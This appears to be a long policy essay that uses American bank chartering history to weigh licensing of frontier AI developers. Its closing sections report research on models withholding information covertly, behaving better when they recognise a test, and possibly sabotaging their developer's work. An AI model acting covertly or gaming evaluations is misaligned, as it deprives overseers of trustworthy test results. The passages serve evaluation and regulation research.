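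### Branch networks in the Depression

States that allowed banks to open branches had fewer bank failures in the 1920s and 1930s. But *Are Branch Banks Better Survivors?* (Carlson 2001) found that banks with branches were more likely to fail than single-office banks, apparently because they held riskier loans and investments.

*Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, a study of national banks in those decades, explains how both can be true. Competition from branch banks drove weak local banks out of business, and the remaining banks were stronger as a group.

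In an invented example, a state without branches has 100 single-office banks. In the Depression, 10 per cent of the 70 sound banks and 40 per cent of the 30 weak ones fail, 19 in all. A second state starts with the same banks, but during the 1920s five branch banks arrive and 20 of the weak banks sell out or close quietly. In the Depression, seven sound banks, four weak banks and one branch bank fail, or 12 out of 85. The failure rate is 14 per cent instead of 19, although a fifth of the branch banks fail.

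The study concludes that this effect did more for stability than the spreading of loans over several places.

In *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline*, Carlson and Mitchener studied incumbent banks in California. Single-office banks that competed with branch networks, especially with Bank of America, were more likely to survive the Depression than those that did not. They had also changed how they operated, in ways that suggest they were trying to cut costs and raise profits.

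This fits poorly with the charter value theory, which predicts that those incumbents would have taken more risk. But Bank of America chose where to open, and it may have preferred towns with better prospects, where local banks would have done well anyway. Comparing towns on either side of the 6,000 line is more reliable because bankers did not choose which side a town was on.

The Californian banks also had time to respond. Competition in the 1920s seems to have forced out weak banks before a disaster strained them all at once, and the closures of single-office banks in ordinary years did limited harm.

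### An average of 1,360 estimates

Many other researchers have looked for a link between competition and stability, mostly in recent data from one or several countries. In 2016 the economists Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect was close to zero.

Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) checked this in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* by recoding the 31 studies from scratch. They matched about 95 per cent of the more than 25,000 values in the original data, then added 762 estimates from 35 other studies.

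The studies measure different things in different units, so both teams converted every estimate to a common scale, the partial correlation coefficient. For a single estimate it is

r = t / √(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and positive values here mean that competition goes with stability. A study with 2,500 observations and a t of 2, which most economists would report as a significant finding, has an r of only 0.04. The square of r is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that competition accounts for, in this case about one part in 600.

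The average of all 1,360 estimates was −0.001, or −0.009 with each study weighted equally. Economists who work with this scale often treat anything under 0.07 in absolute value as small.

Zigraiova and Havranek also suspected that researchers or journals tended to leave out results in which competition helps stability. Correcting for that raised their averages to between 0.005 and 0.065, and three of the six were significant. Bandaranayake and colleagues applied the same methods to the larger sample and got averages of 0.009 to 0.054, none of them significant. The larger sample gave less support to the original study's claims about which kinds of research find larger effects.

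An average near zero could mean that competition hardly matters, that it helps in some settings and hurts in others, or that the studies measure it poorly. Many of the studies use the Lerner index, the gap between a bank's price and its marginal cost as a share of the price. A bank that cuts its costs scores higher on this index and so seems to have more market power, even if it cut them because of tough competition. Other studies use the market share of the largest three or five banks. That measure would have missed the change in incumbents' behaviour around the 6,000 line in towns where no new bank opened, because the number of banks there stayed the same.

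The pooled average is good evidence against the claim that more competition always makes banks riskier, or always makes them safer. It is weaker evidence about what a change in entry rules would do, because an entry licence affects the threat of new rivals, which few of these measures capture.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of competition | What else changed | Risk when competition was stronger |
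|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley | Looser limits on banks, 1970–86 | Much of the banking business | Higher |
| Furlong and Kwan | None directly; compares charter values, 1986–2003 | Capital and supervision | Higher where charters were worth less, but the link faded |
| Carlson and colleagues | Cheaper entry below 6,000 people | Size of likely newcomers | Incumbents failed more often |
| Jayaratne and Strahan | Freedom to open branches | Spread of loans, takeovers | Loan losses fell |
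| Jiang and colleagues | Nearness of newly admitted rivals | Less, by design | Higher |
| Carlson and Mitchener | Branch networks in California | Possibly the towns' prospects | Incumbents survived more often |
| Bandaranayake and colleagues | Many measures | Varies by study | About the same |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Carlson and colleagues tracked whether banks that were already open became riskier. Jayaratne and Strahan measured the quality of lending across a whole state, which improves if careful banks grow and careless ones shrink, even when no bank changes its habits. Competition can therefore make a typical existing bank take more risk and still make the system safer, provided weak banks exit without doing much damage.

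Supervision probably explains some of the rest. In the 1880s a bank's owners had little to restrain them except their own money, the value of their charter and the chance that depositors would leave. The effect of protection looks large in that period, but it had faded by the late 1990s, when banks held more capital and examiners stepped in earlier. Most of the pooled studies cover modern, supervised banks. *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in Financial Markets* (Corbae and Levine, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which rules that make executives care more about a bank's long-run value reduce the extra risk that competition brings.

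Frontier AI today is more like small-town banking in the 1880s than modern banking. There are only a few incumbents, and no American law gives an official the power to examine them as a bank examiner would. If that comparison holds, an entry licence might make the existing developers more careful. But if the licence's conditions worked as well as bank supervision, limiting entry would add less.

The evidence from the 6,000 line cannot show whether a regulator would keep out reckless applicants, because entry there depended on money and nobody judged the founders. It also concerns insolvency, which bankers had strong reason to fear. An AI developer can do great harm without going bankrupt, and fear of losing its licence would restrain it only if it expected the regulator to notice careless work.

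The weeding out that Jayaratne and Strahan found carries over less well to AI developers. A bank that lends carelessly usually takes losses within a few years, and more careful rivals can then win its customers. A developer that skips safety tests saves money and releases sooner, so it may gain customers until something goes wrong.

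## Whom bank charters favoured, and why

Even if protection from rivals made some banks more careful, legislators may have protected those banks for other reasons. American records allow an unusually direct check of this, because they list who applied for a bank charter, who got one, who received the shares and sometimes what the shares then sold for.

### Charters by act of the legislature

Until 1838 the New York legislature passed a separate law for each new bank. In 1804 it also banned banking by firms without a charter, which protected the banks that had one. The Republican majority had just refused a charter to the Merchants Bank, whose founders belonged to the rival Federalist party. The bank got its charter in 1805. Bodenhorn (2017) recounts in *Opening Access* that six legislators testified that the bank's supporters had promised them up to 50 shares for their votes and offered to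 buy the shares back at $20 to $25 above the issue price.

In 1812 the founders of the Bank of America, a planned New York City bank, offered the state $100,000 if it chartered no other bank in the city for ten years, and another $100,000 if it chartered none for 20. The existing banks lobbied against the charter. Ambrose Spencer, a judge on the council that reviewed new laws, objected that another large bank would make every bank less secure, but he also acknowledged that his own shares in an existing bank would probably lose value. The governor sent the legislature home for several weeks because of bribery, and one of the new bank's lobbyists went to prison, but the charter passed easily when the members came back.

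Reformers then made charters harder to get. From 1821 the state constitution required a two-thirds majority in both houses. Critics predicted that founders would just have to persuade more legislators, by whatever means. Only 12 new banks got charters in the next eight years, but the bribery continued. After a scandal over the Chemical Bank's charter in 1824, the senate punished only its doorkeeper, who had demanded $1,000 and a job for his son.

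From the mid-1820s the future president Martin Van Buren and his Democratic party machine turned chartering into a reward for party work in New York. Between 1830 and 1837 the state assembly received 535 petitions for bank charters. Its committees turned 236 of them into bills, 53 of which became law (Bodenhorn 2006, *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*).

The 1836 charter of the Oneida Bank in Utica favoured people with political connections. The legislature named 11 commissioners to divide the bank's 4,000 shares among applicants. The commissioners expected far more applications than shares, so they had local party workers sign up as many loyal Democrats as possible. Many of these people put up no money. They signed a form letting someone else sell their shares and received the profit within days. A Utica grocer told investigators that he deserved his five shares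 partly because he had been active in politics. Six state legislators representing the county, all of whom had voted for the charter, got ten shares each. The bank had 632 shareholders in August and 226 in November, by which time one commissioner owned 204 shares.

The rise in the share price gives a rough measure of the rent from the charter. Shares rose by $5 to $10 each soon after the commissioners handed them out, so investors thought the bank was worth $20,000 to $40,000 more than its owners had paid in. If anyone could have opened a similar bank next door, investors wouldn't have paid much extra. The figure leaves out whatever insiders gained from easier loans.

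The historian Brian Murphy doubts that banks were so partisan, since few financiers would turn down a good loan because of the borrower's politics. Bodenhorn (2021), in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York*, replies that a bank can favour its friends when far more people want loans than it can serve. The evidence is stronger for shares than for loans, because legislative committees printed the details of how commissioners divided the shares, whereas most of what historians know about lending to insiders in New York is anecdotal.

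The system left New York short of banks. In 1830 it had about $12 of bank capital per person, against $32 in Massachusetts, and two-thirds of its counties had no bank. The first draft of Van Buren's 1829 banking law would have let anyone open a bank, but he had that part removed because the party would have lost control of charters. The state opened banking to anyone only after a financial panic in 1837 helped the opposition Whigs win the legislature. Governor William Marcy, one of Van Buren's lieutenants, signed the new law reluctantly. Access to charters had been widening before Van Buren's coalition took over, so a chartering system can become more closed as well as more open.

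### How a state's revenue shaped its policy

Legislators also had to consider the state's budget. The federal constitution had stopped the states from printing money, and Legler, Sylla and Wallis (1987), in *Banks and State Public Finance in the New Republic*, found that income from chartered banks soon became an important replacement. They later argued that the form of this income determined how many banks a state wanted.

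A state that owned bank shares gained from having few banks, while a state that taxed bank capital gained from having many. Suppose a town has one bank with $1 million of capital that earns 10 per cent a year, and a second bank of the same size would cut both banks' earnings to 6 per cent. If the state owns half of the first bank, its income falls from $50,000 to $30,000 when the second one opens. If the state instead taxes bank capital at half of 1 per cent, its income rises from $5,000 to $10,000. Pennsylvania earned a good deal from charter fees, which also gave it a reason to limit the number of banks, since founders will pay more for a charter when there are few banks.

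Lu and Wallis (2017) summarise this argument in *Banks, Politics, and Political Parties* and place New York among the states that owned bank shares. But revenue explains New York less well than it does the other two. Banks supplied more than a tenth of its state revenue in only one decade, when the average state got about a fifth. Van Buren's party stood to gain more from choosing the shareholders than the treasury did from the dividends.

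### How Massachusetts opened banking

Massachusetts began with a system as partisan as New York's. The Federalists controlled the state for most of the period before 1811. Lu and Wallis matched the names of bank presidents and directors with lists of state legislators. Of the bankers in 1810, 47 sat in the legislature at some point in their lives. Thirty-eight of them were Federalists and five belonged to the rival Democratic-Republicans, although the Federalists held only about 60 per cent of the seats.

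The men denied bank charters were themselves well connected. Benjamin Crowninshield, whose family spent years trying to get a charter for a bank in Salem, later became secretary of the navy, and the bank's next president was a justice of the US Supreme Court.

In 1811 the Democratic-Republicans won the governorship and both houses. They chartered the Salem bank and a much larger State Bank, and named mostly their own legislators as its directors. They also refused to renew the charters of the existing banks, all but one of which were due to expire in 1812. The Federalists recovered the governorship and the lower house just in time to save their banks.

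They wrote the State Bank's terms into every renewed charter, including a yearly tax of half of 1 per cent on capital, rather than go back to the old system. Lu and Wallis think both parties had seen that a hostile majority could close their banks, and preferred rules that no majority could easily turn against them. This is a guess about motives, but later laws fit it. In 1829 the state made all new and renewed charters identical and added a clause that any new privilege granted to one bank would extend to the others. By then the tax had given almost everyone in politics a reason to want more banks, as it supplied over 60 per cent of the state's revenue between 1825 and 1834.

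By 1830 Massachusetts had 4.7 per cent of the country's people and 20 per cent of its banks. In 1851 the state passed a general law that let founders open a bank without a special act, and only four applied under it. If the legislature had still been keeping many founders out, far more would have applied. New York's legislature had been keeping many out, and 449 banks opened in 25 years under that state's general law of 1838, although some of these were old banks whose charters had run out.

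Under open entry, a founder no longer needed to belong to the ruling party, but banking did not become a business for ordinary people. Until about 1850, nearly every Massachusetts bank whose directors are known had at least one who served in the legislature at some point. Boston's bankers remained about 50% richer than other wealthy taxpayers.

### Free banking and what it cost noteholders

The 1838 New York law became the model for what Americans called free banking. By 1860 eighteen states had passed a version of it, though several hardly used it.

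At the time, each bank printed its own notes, which it promised to exchange for gold or silver coin. Under the older system, founders had to persuade legislators of the need for a new bank and of their own competence to run it. A free banking law dropped both tests and let anyone with a minimum amount of capital open a bank, provided that they deposited government bonds with a state official to back its notes. If the bank refused to pay coin for even one note, the state closed it, sold the bonds and repaid the noteholders with the proceeds.

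Free banking has a poor reputation because of "wildcat" banks, which supposedly opened offices in places so remote that only wildcats lived there. Dwyer (1996) explains in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* that a remote office made notes harder to redeem, so the bank could keep less coin and earn more. Older textbooks took such banks as proof that banking destroys itself without close regulation.

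Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, examined the state auditors' reports for four states. About half of the 709 free banks there closed before 1863, but most of the closed banks paid their noteholders in full. Rolnick and Weber counted a bank as failed only if its noteholders received less than face value.

| State | Free banks | Share that failed | Loss on each dollar of a failed bank's notes | Estimated total loss |
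|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 8% | 26 cents | $597,000 |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 26% | 24 cents | $503,000 |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 31% | 11 to 15 cents | $374,000 |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 56% | 71 cents | $165,000 |

Noteholders' losses come to about $1.6 million, or between $1.4 million and $2.1 million depending on how one treats banks with missing records. These totals are slightly higher than those in Rockoff (1974), *The Free Banking Era*, the first attempt to estimate the losses. In New York, losses average about $24,000 a year, in a state whose free banks had $23 million of notes in circulation in 1855. The totals exclude losses to depositors and shareholders, whom the laws did not try to protect, and the trouble of redeeming notes through a state office.

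Jaremski (2010), in *Free Bank Failures*, found that almost 30 per cent of 872 free banks failed to repay noteholders in full, compared with 15 per cent in Rolnick and Weber's smaller set from four states. The two figures are consistent only if most free banks elsewhere failed, or if Jaremski classified some banks differently. Either way, New York's good results are not typical of free banking.

New York's free banks can be compared with the state's older system, in which the legislature chose who could open a bank. An 1829 law had added a fund, paid for by the banks, to cover the debts of any that failed. Noteholders lost a good deal when free banks failed in the 1840s, but by the 1850s the loss rate was well below that of the 11 failed banks in the older scheme, according to Bodenhorn. Legislators who handed out charters for party loyalty were poor judges of bankers, so the public lost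 little protection when the legislature stopped choosing.

### Fraud or falling bond prices

Economists have disagreed about why so many free banks failed outside New York, and their two explanations would call for different remedies.

Rockoff blamed some of the laws for letting banks issue notes up to the face value of state bonds that sold for less. If a $1,000 bond sold for $700, a bank's founder could buy it, print $1,000 of notes against it, spend them and disappear with a $300 profit. The noteholders would get the $700 bond, or 70 cents on the dollar. A state could prevent this by counting bonds at their market price or by screening out dishonest founders.

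Rolnick and Weber argued in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (1982) that most of the failures involved no fraud. Suppose an honest bank pays $1,000 for a 20-year bond yielding 6 per cent and prints $900 of notes against it. If investors then demand 8 per cent on such bonds, its price falls to about $800. Noteholders can ask for coin at any time, but the bond will not be worth $1,000 again for years, so a bank with no other assets can pay them only about 89 cents on the dollar. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 for much the same reason. Screening the founders would not have prevented these failures, because they had done what the law required.

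The timing of the failures helps show whether fraud or falling bond prices caused them. Founders who planned to cheat would have disappeared soon after opening, in any year when bonds were cheap enough, while a fall in bond prices would hit old and new banks together. Rolnick and Weber found that most failures came in periods of falling bond prices. In Wisconsin, which had allowed free banking since 1852, all 37 failures came in 1860 and 1861, as the Civil War approached. In Illinois, Southern state bonds made up over 42 per cent of the bonds backing the notes, and their prices dropped by more than 30 per cent when the war began.

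Minnesota looks more like a case of fraud, or at least of gross carelessness by the state. A loss of 71 cents on the dollar is too large to come from an ordinary fall in bond prices, which suggests that the bonds were never worth what officials had accepted them for.

In *Illinois Free Banking Experience*, Economopoulos (1988) objected that Rolnick and Weber had not tested their argument on all the available evidence. Jaremski later did so with the yearly balance sheets of almost every bank of the period, and found that the underlying problem was the rule requiring banks to back their notes with bonds. Banks that made more loans and issued fewer notes were less likely to fail. In *Free banking*, a dissertation from the same year as that study, Jaremski calls the system "flawed by construction" but finds that many banks adjusted to the risk.

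Most of the losses came from a bad safety rule, the bond requirement, and open entry mattered mainly because it let more banks follow that rule. The requirement also suited state governments, since every new bank had to buy government debt.

A licence for AI developers could go wrong in a similar way. A regulator that licenses anyone who meets published conditions has little room for favouritism, but public safety then depends on the quality of those conditions. If they require every developer to rely on the same test for dangerous abilities, a flaw in that test would expose all of them. Some discretion would let the regulator respond when it saw the flaw, but would also give it more room for favouritism.

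### The politics of branching limits

In the 1860s Congress adopted much of the free banking model for national banks, so founders with enough capital could usually get a charter. After that, the main way to protect a bank was to limit where its competitors could open offices. In *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation*, White (1982) treats the resulting coexistence of state and national charters as the starting point for a long contest among interest groups over the rules.

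The McFadden Act of 1927 let national banks open branches only in their home city, and only where the state allowed its own banks to have branches. In 1996 the economists Nicholas Economides, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia tested whether small banks had helped bring about such limits. In their model, small banks with one office competed with large banks that had many. The small banks gained both from limits on branches and from federal deposit insurance, which made their deposits as safe as those of a large bank. Congressional voting records also showed stronger support for the Act's limits in states with many small, poorly capitalised banks.

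This voting pattern is hard to reconcile with a concern for safety, because customers of weak local banks would have gained most from a large competitor. But the votes don't establish motive, since a representative from a state with weak banks might honestly have feared that branch banks would bring down the local ones all at once.

Most states began to drop their limits in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1999 the economists Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan studied why some states did so years before others. For each year, they estimated the chance that a state that still had limits would remove them, based on the make-up of its banks, businesses and government.

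States relaxed their limits on bank branching earlier where small banks held a smaller share of bank assets, where small banks were financially weaker than large ones, and where many small firms depended on bank loans and stood to gain from competition. In states where banks could sell insurance, a large insurance industry delayed the change, presumably because insurers did not want stronger rivals. The same interests helped to predict how members of Congress voted on interstate branching in 1994.

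Kroszner and Strahan also suggest that the limits collapsed when they did because cash machines and money market funds had given customers alternatives to the bank in town. A local monopoly was then worth less, and small banks had less reason to fight for it. If they are right, economic change weakened the protection before legislators removed it.

Their result also makes it harder to interpret studies that compare banks before and after branching reform. States did not reform at random times, so some of the improvement credited to the reforms may come from whatever had weakened the small banks' influence.

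### Borrowers who wanted fewer banks

Small banks needed allies to keep these laws for half a century. Their allies included some of their own borrowers, even though a bank without competitors can charge more.

The economists Charles Calomiris and Carlos Ramirez explain this as a kind of insurance. A bank with branches across a state can respond to a drought in one county by lending elsewhere. A bank with a single office depends on local farmers surviving, so it has a reason to renew their loans. Suppose a farmer owes $5,000 and pays an extra percentage point of interest, or $50 a year, because the town has only one bank. If harvests fail one year in ten and losing credit in such a year would cost the farmer $1,000, the extra $500 in interest over the decade is worth paying.

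Landowners with valuable farms had the most reason to oppose bank branches because they had the most to protect. But a bank that lent only to local farmers was poor insurance for them, since a drought that ruined the farmers could also ruin the bank. Many of the banks that closed in the 1920s were small ones in farming areas.

Raghuram Rajan and Rodney Ramcharan reported in 2011 that, in the early twentieth century, American counties where a few people owned most of the farmland had fewer banks per person and more expensive credit. Large landowners could borrow anyway, and some lent money themselves, so they may have preferred that small farmers had nowhere else to borrow.

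Frontier AI also has large customers who might prefer few suppliers. A hospital group or defence ministry that has built its systems around one developer's model would want that developer to stay in business and keep supporting the model. Their support for a strict licence would be sincere, but it would not show that the licence made anyone else safer.

### Questions that would show capture early

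Historians of bank charters could study hundreds of petitions and thousands of shareholders. Frontier AI has perhaps seven developers, too few for statistics, so anyone watching for capture would have to read the individual decisions. Most signs of capture can have an innocent explanation, but an official should have to give it.

- **Which applications have received no answer?** In New York, 299 of the 535 petitions never reached the floor as a bill, so nobody had to vote against them. An AI regulator could publish the date of each application and the reason for any long delay.
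- **Would an incumbent that objects to a newcomer on safety grounds pass the test it proposes?** Judge Spencer's objection could have applied to the bank whose shares he owned.
- **Does anyone's promise to the government depend on how many licences it grants?** Few applicants would be as open about this as the founders of the Bank of America. A modern version might be an offer of cheap models for public agencies, or of new data centres, that makes sense only if competitors stay out.
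- **How does the government earn money from licensed firms?** If it owns shares in a developer, a new competitor lowers their value. If it taxes each licensee's computing power, it gains from every approval, which could tempt it to approve too many.
- **Do all licensees have the same terms?** Massachusetts extended any new privilege to every bank. An exemption that one developer has negotiated in private is easier to spot under such a rule.
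- **What is the licence itself worth to a buyer?** A firm that buys a licensed developer without wanting its models or staff is doing what investors do in "charter strip" deals.
- **Who attends when the law comes up for review?** Small banks had a strong reason to defend branching limits every year, while the founders and borrowers who would have gained from repeal were scattered or did not yet know it. A date on which the licence expires unless legislators renew it would at least make its defenders argue for it in public.

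## Judging whether a regulator can tell safe applicants from unsafe ones

An honest agency might choose bankers better than legislators who rewarded party loyalty did, but it would still need a test that predicts how an applicant will behave years later. Without one, licensing can reduce the number of firms, and perhaps make them more careful by protecting their profits, but the regulator will admit firms no safer than those it rejects.

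### Wrong admissions and wrong refusals

A regulator can admit a firm that goes on to do harm, or refuse a firm that would have been safe. Suppose that 1,000 founders apply to open banks and that 128 of the banks would fail. If the regulator refuses 264 applicants by drawing lots, the failure rate among the rest stays at 12.8 per cent. A regulator with a fairly good test might instead refuse 90 of the 128 founders whose banks would fail and 174 of the 872 whose banks would be sound, which is also 264 in total. Of the 736 banks that then open, 38 fail, or about 5 per cent, but two-thirds of the rejected founders would have run sound banks.

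Officials hear much more about applicants they wrongly approve than about those they wrongly reject. A failed bank leaves angry creditors and a record of who approved it, while a bank that never opened has no customers to complain. According to *Phoenix Rising*, a guide for bank founders by the law firm Vedder Price, critics attacked the FDIC after the financial crisis for approving so many new banks, and it then became hesitant to approve more.

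Drug regulation developed under similar pressure. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, recounts how more than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. People who die because a drug has not been approved seldom know that it exists. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were an exception, and their protests helped speed up approvals.

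An official may be right to fear wrong admissions more than wrong refusals. If a wrong admission does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the official should refuse anyone whose chance of doing that harm is above about 1 in 1,000. But applying this rule requires a test that can tell a developer with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 1 in 5,000 chance. Nobody has a test that precise, so an AI regulator who tried to follow the rule might refuse everyone.

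### How new banks have fared

Since 1991 every new American bank has needed the FDIC's approval. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016), a study by two FDIC economists, followed 1,042 community banks (mostly small local lenders) that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them (12.8 per cent) had failed, compared with 4.9 per cent of small established banks.

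Comparing new banks with established ones doesn't prove that the licensing test was useless, because nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done. They might have failed twice as often as the approved ones. New banks are also fragile because they start with few regular depositors and high costs for their size.

New banks made up 27 per cent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015, but those failures cost the insurance fund about $8.9 billion, only 14 per cent of the total. One older lender, IndyMac, cost it more than $12 billion. In 2015, 634 of the new banks were still operating, with $214 billion of loans. A stricter test for newcomers would have prevented some of the $8.9 billion in losses and some of that lending, but not IndyMac's failure.

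Lee and Yom also compared the banks that failed with those that survived. The failed banks had less capital, lower earnings and more bad loans, and they held about 20 per cent of their assets in construction and land development loans, twice the share at the surviving banks. All these measures date from after the banks opened, so they don't show what an examiner could have seen in the applications.

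Even after new banks opened, the warning signs came late. Five years before failure, the banks that failed had higher median earnings than those that survived or merged, and their accounts began to deteriorate only about three years before failure. An examiner who ranked the new banks by profit would have put many of the future failures near the top.

Luck and location also mattered. In Georgia 42 of the 112 new banks failed, compared with 8 of 123 in California. Differences in the founders' competence are unlikely to explain so large a gap. To predict the Georgia failures, a regulator would have had to predict the local property crash, which the founders, their investors and the FDIC all missed.

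The closest thing to a test of screening at entry comes from an earlier period. *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (DeYoung, 2000) tracked 1,664 banks, opened between 1980 and 1985, for up to about 14 years. About 23 per cent failed, compared with 8 per cent of small established banks in the same markets. New banks with more capital, higher profits and fewer bad loans at the end of their first year were more likely to survive. Capital did not predict the long-run survival of established banks, so it seems to matter most at the start, when regulators can most easily insist on it.

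DeYoung also compared banks chartered under strict and lenient entry rules. In the 1980s the OCC generally left it to the market to decide whether a town had room for another bank, while many states refused charters where they thought existing banks met the need. If these needs tests had selected sounder banks, new state banks should have failed less often than new national ones. DeYoung found no difference after allowing for the banks' finances and local conditions. This suggests that the tests kept founders out without selecting sounder banks, although state officials may have faced weaker applicants, which would hide some of the tests' benefit.

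### Watching new banks for longer

A regulator who can't judge applicants well before licensing them can watch them closely after they open. The FDIC used to give new banks special supervision for three years, which ended before most of the risk. New banks start with so much capital that they hardly ever fail at first. DeYoung estimates that their risk of failure stays near zero for two years, passes that of established banks after nearly five, and peaks at about nine. The failed banks in Lee and Yom's study lasted a little over seven years on average.

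By 2005, FDIC staff already counted a bank as young until it was eight years old when they monitored it off-site (Yom 2005, *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*). So the FDIC had good reason in 2009 to extend special supervision of new banks to seven years, which would cover the period when a failing bank's accounts usually start to worsen.

Whether the longer period prevented failures is unknown, because hardly any banks opened before the FDIC went back to three years in 2016.

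Some states also barred anyone from buying a bank in its first few years, supposedly to deter speculators from applying for charters. DeYoung found that new banks in those states were more likely to fail, presumably because stronger banks could not buy struggling ones.

### Regulators in 107 countries

American data cover only one country, and its regulators are experienced. For *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2002), Barth, Caprio and Levine surveyed regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999. They asked what share of applications each country had refused, what a founder needed for a licence, and whether the country limited foreign banks. They compared the answers with the size and efficiency of each country's banks and with whether it had suffered a major banking crisis.

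Cross-country research found no sign that restricting entry made banks more stable, even where supervisors were weak and strict licensing might have been most useful. Stricter licence requirements were associated with slightly higher running costs. Countries that refused a larger share of applicants tended to have more corrupt governments and more state-owned banks.

Countries that limited foreign banks were more likely to have had a crisis, although the share of assets that foreign banks owned made no difference. The possibility of entry also mattered around the 6,000-person line in nineteenth-century America, even where nobody entered, but there it made incumbents riskier. Foreign banks may affect incumbents differently because they often bring capital and experience that local founders lack.

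Barth and colleagues also compared official supervision with monitoring by outsiders. They scored countries on outside monitoring, giving points for licensed audits, credit ratings, public disclosure and the absence of deposit insurance. Countries that scored higher had larger banking sectors, narrower interest margins and fewer bad loans. The formal powers of supervisors had no comparable benefit. But countries with more outside monitoring did not have fewer banking crises, which are the closer parallel to what people fear from AI.

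These comparisons can't establish cause. The survey recorded the rules at one point in time, mostly after the crises being studied, so a country might have shut out foreign banks because of a crisis. Corruption could also cause both arbitrary refusals and bad banks. Barth and colleagues used statistical methods to reduce these problems but still called their results tentative. The share of applications refused is also a poor measure of strictness, as the OCC's years without applications showed.

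Some of the survey answers are doubtful too. *Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2013) describes countries that gave the same answer about a technical rule in three surveys and a different one in the fourth. Barth, Caprio and Levine had to check official documents to find out whether the law had changed. The results are reasonable evidence against the claim that a regulator who refuses many applicants will have a safe industry, but much weaker evidence that refusals cause corruption or crises.

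### What an AI regulator could assess before training

A bank's founders propose a kind of business that thousands of people have run before, whereas a developer applying to train a frontier model wants to build something whose abilities nobody yet knows.

*Certified Safe* describes how a regulator might judge whether a model is safe, borrowing from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large threshold would first need a Training Authorization. It would have to submit details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model only after passing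 every experiment.

A regulator could check some of an applicant's safety measures before training begins. Inspectors can time a practice shutdown, ask who has the authority to stop a training run, or hire people to try to steal a file.

The estimate of the model's abilities is much harder to check. *Certified Safe* itself warns that abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly as models grew. It suggests testing partly trained versions of a model to see how predictable its progress is. If that worked, the regulator could let a training run begin and stop it partway if necessary, so the decision before training would matter less.

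The aircraft comparison is also only partly reassuring. *Certified Safe* cites the very low number of deaths on American commercial flights, but the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and its officials did not fully understand a new piece of flight-control software. An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as heavily for safety assessments.

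Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that a licensing body could tell safe applicants from unsafe ones. Crash tests work because engineers know what car accidents look like, but developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change a model's behaviour, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

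Guha and colleagues do find one working example, the Food and Drug Administration. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI. Most of these do one narrow job, such as reading a type of scan, so the agency can compare the result with a correct answer. Even for these devices, it is still working out how much a maker may change one before applying again. Its reviews of new drugs took a median of 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, far too long for a frontier model.

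Guha and colleagues also expect the government to struggle to hire enough technical staff. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short summary of their argument, estimates that setting up an agency and writing its criteria would take months, if not years. Anyone who thinks a licence will be necessary therefore has a good reason to start early. Guha and colleagues suggest first running trial schemes in which regulators and developers test products together.

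### How far tests of a finished model can be trusted

Once a model exists, the regulator can test it, but the results may not settle whether it is safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against people using the model to make weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its tests could not rule this out. A company can respond to such a result by adding safeguards, but a licensing official has to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

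A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported on training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert behaviour, such as withholding information from its user. The rate of covert acts in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness made covert acts rarer, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

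Even if a model could not recognise tests, a regulator would need to run a great many of them. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous less than once in a million tasks, the regulator would have to see it complete about three million test tasks without a dangerous act, because a model that misbehaves exactly once in a million would pass that test about 5 per cent of the time. If the public then gave the model a billion tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean a thousand dangerous acts a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

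Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial safety case on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step.

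This is encouraging, because an outsider with access to confidential evidence could follow the reasoning and find weak points in it. But Anthropic published the case months after it had released the model. Part of the argument also relied on the model's limited capabilities, so that part would be weaker for a more capable successor. The case would have helped a regulator decide whether to allow the release, but it would have been much less useful in deciding whether to allow the successor to be trained.

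### Objections to the gate, and a reply

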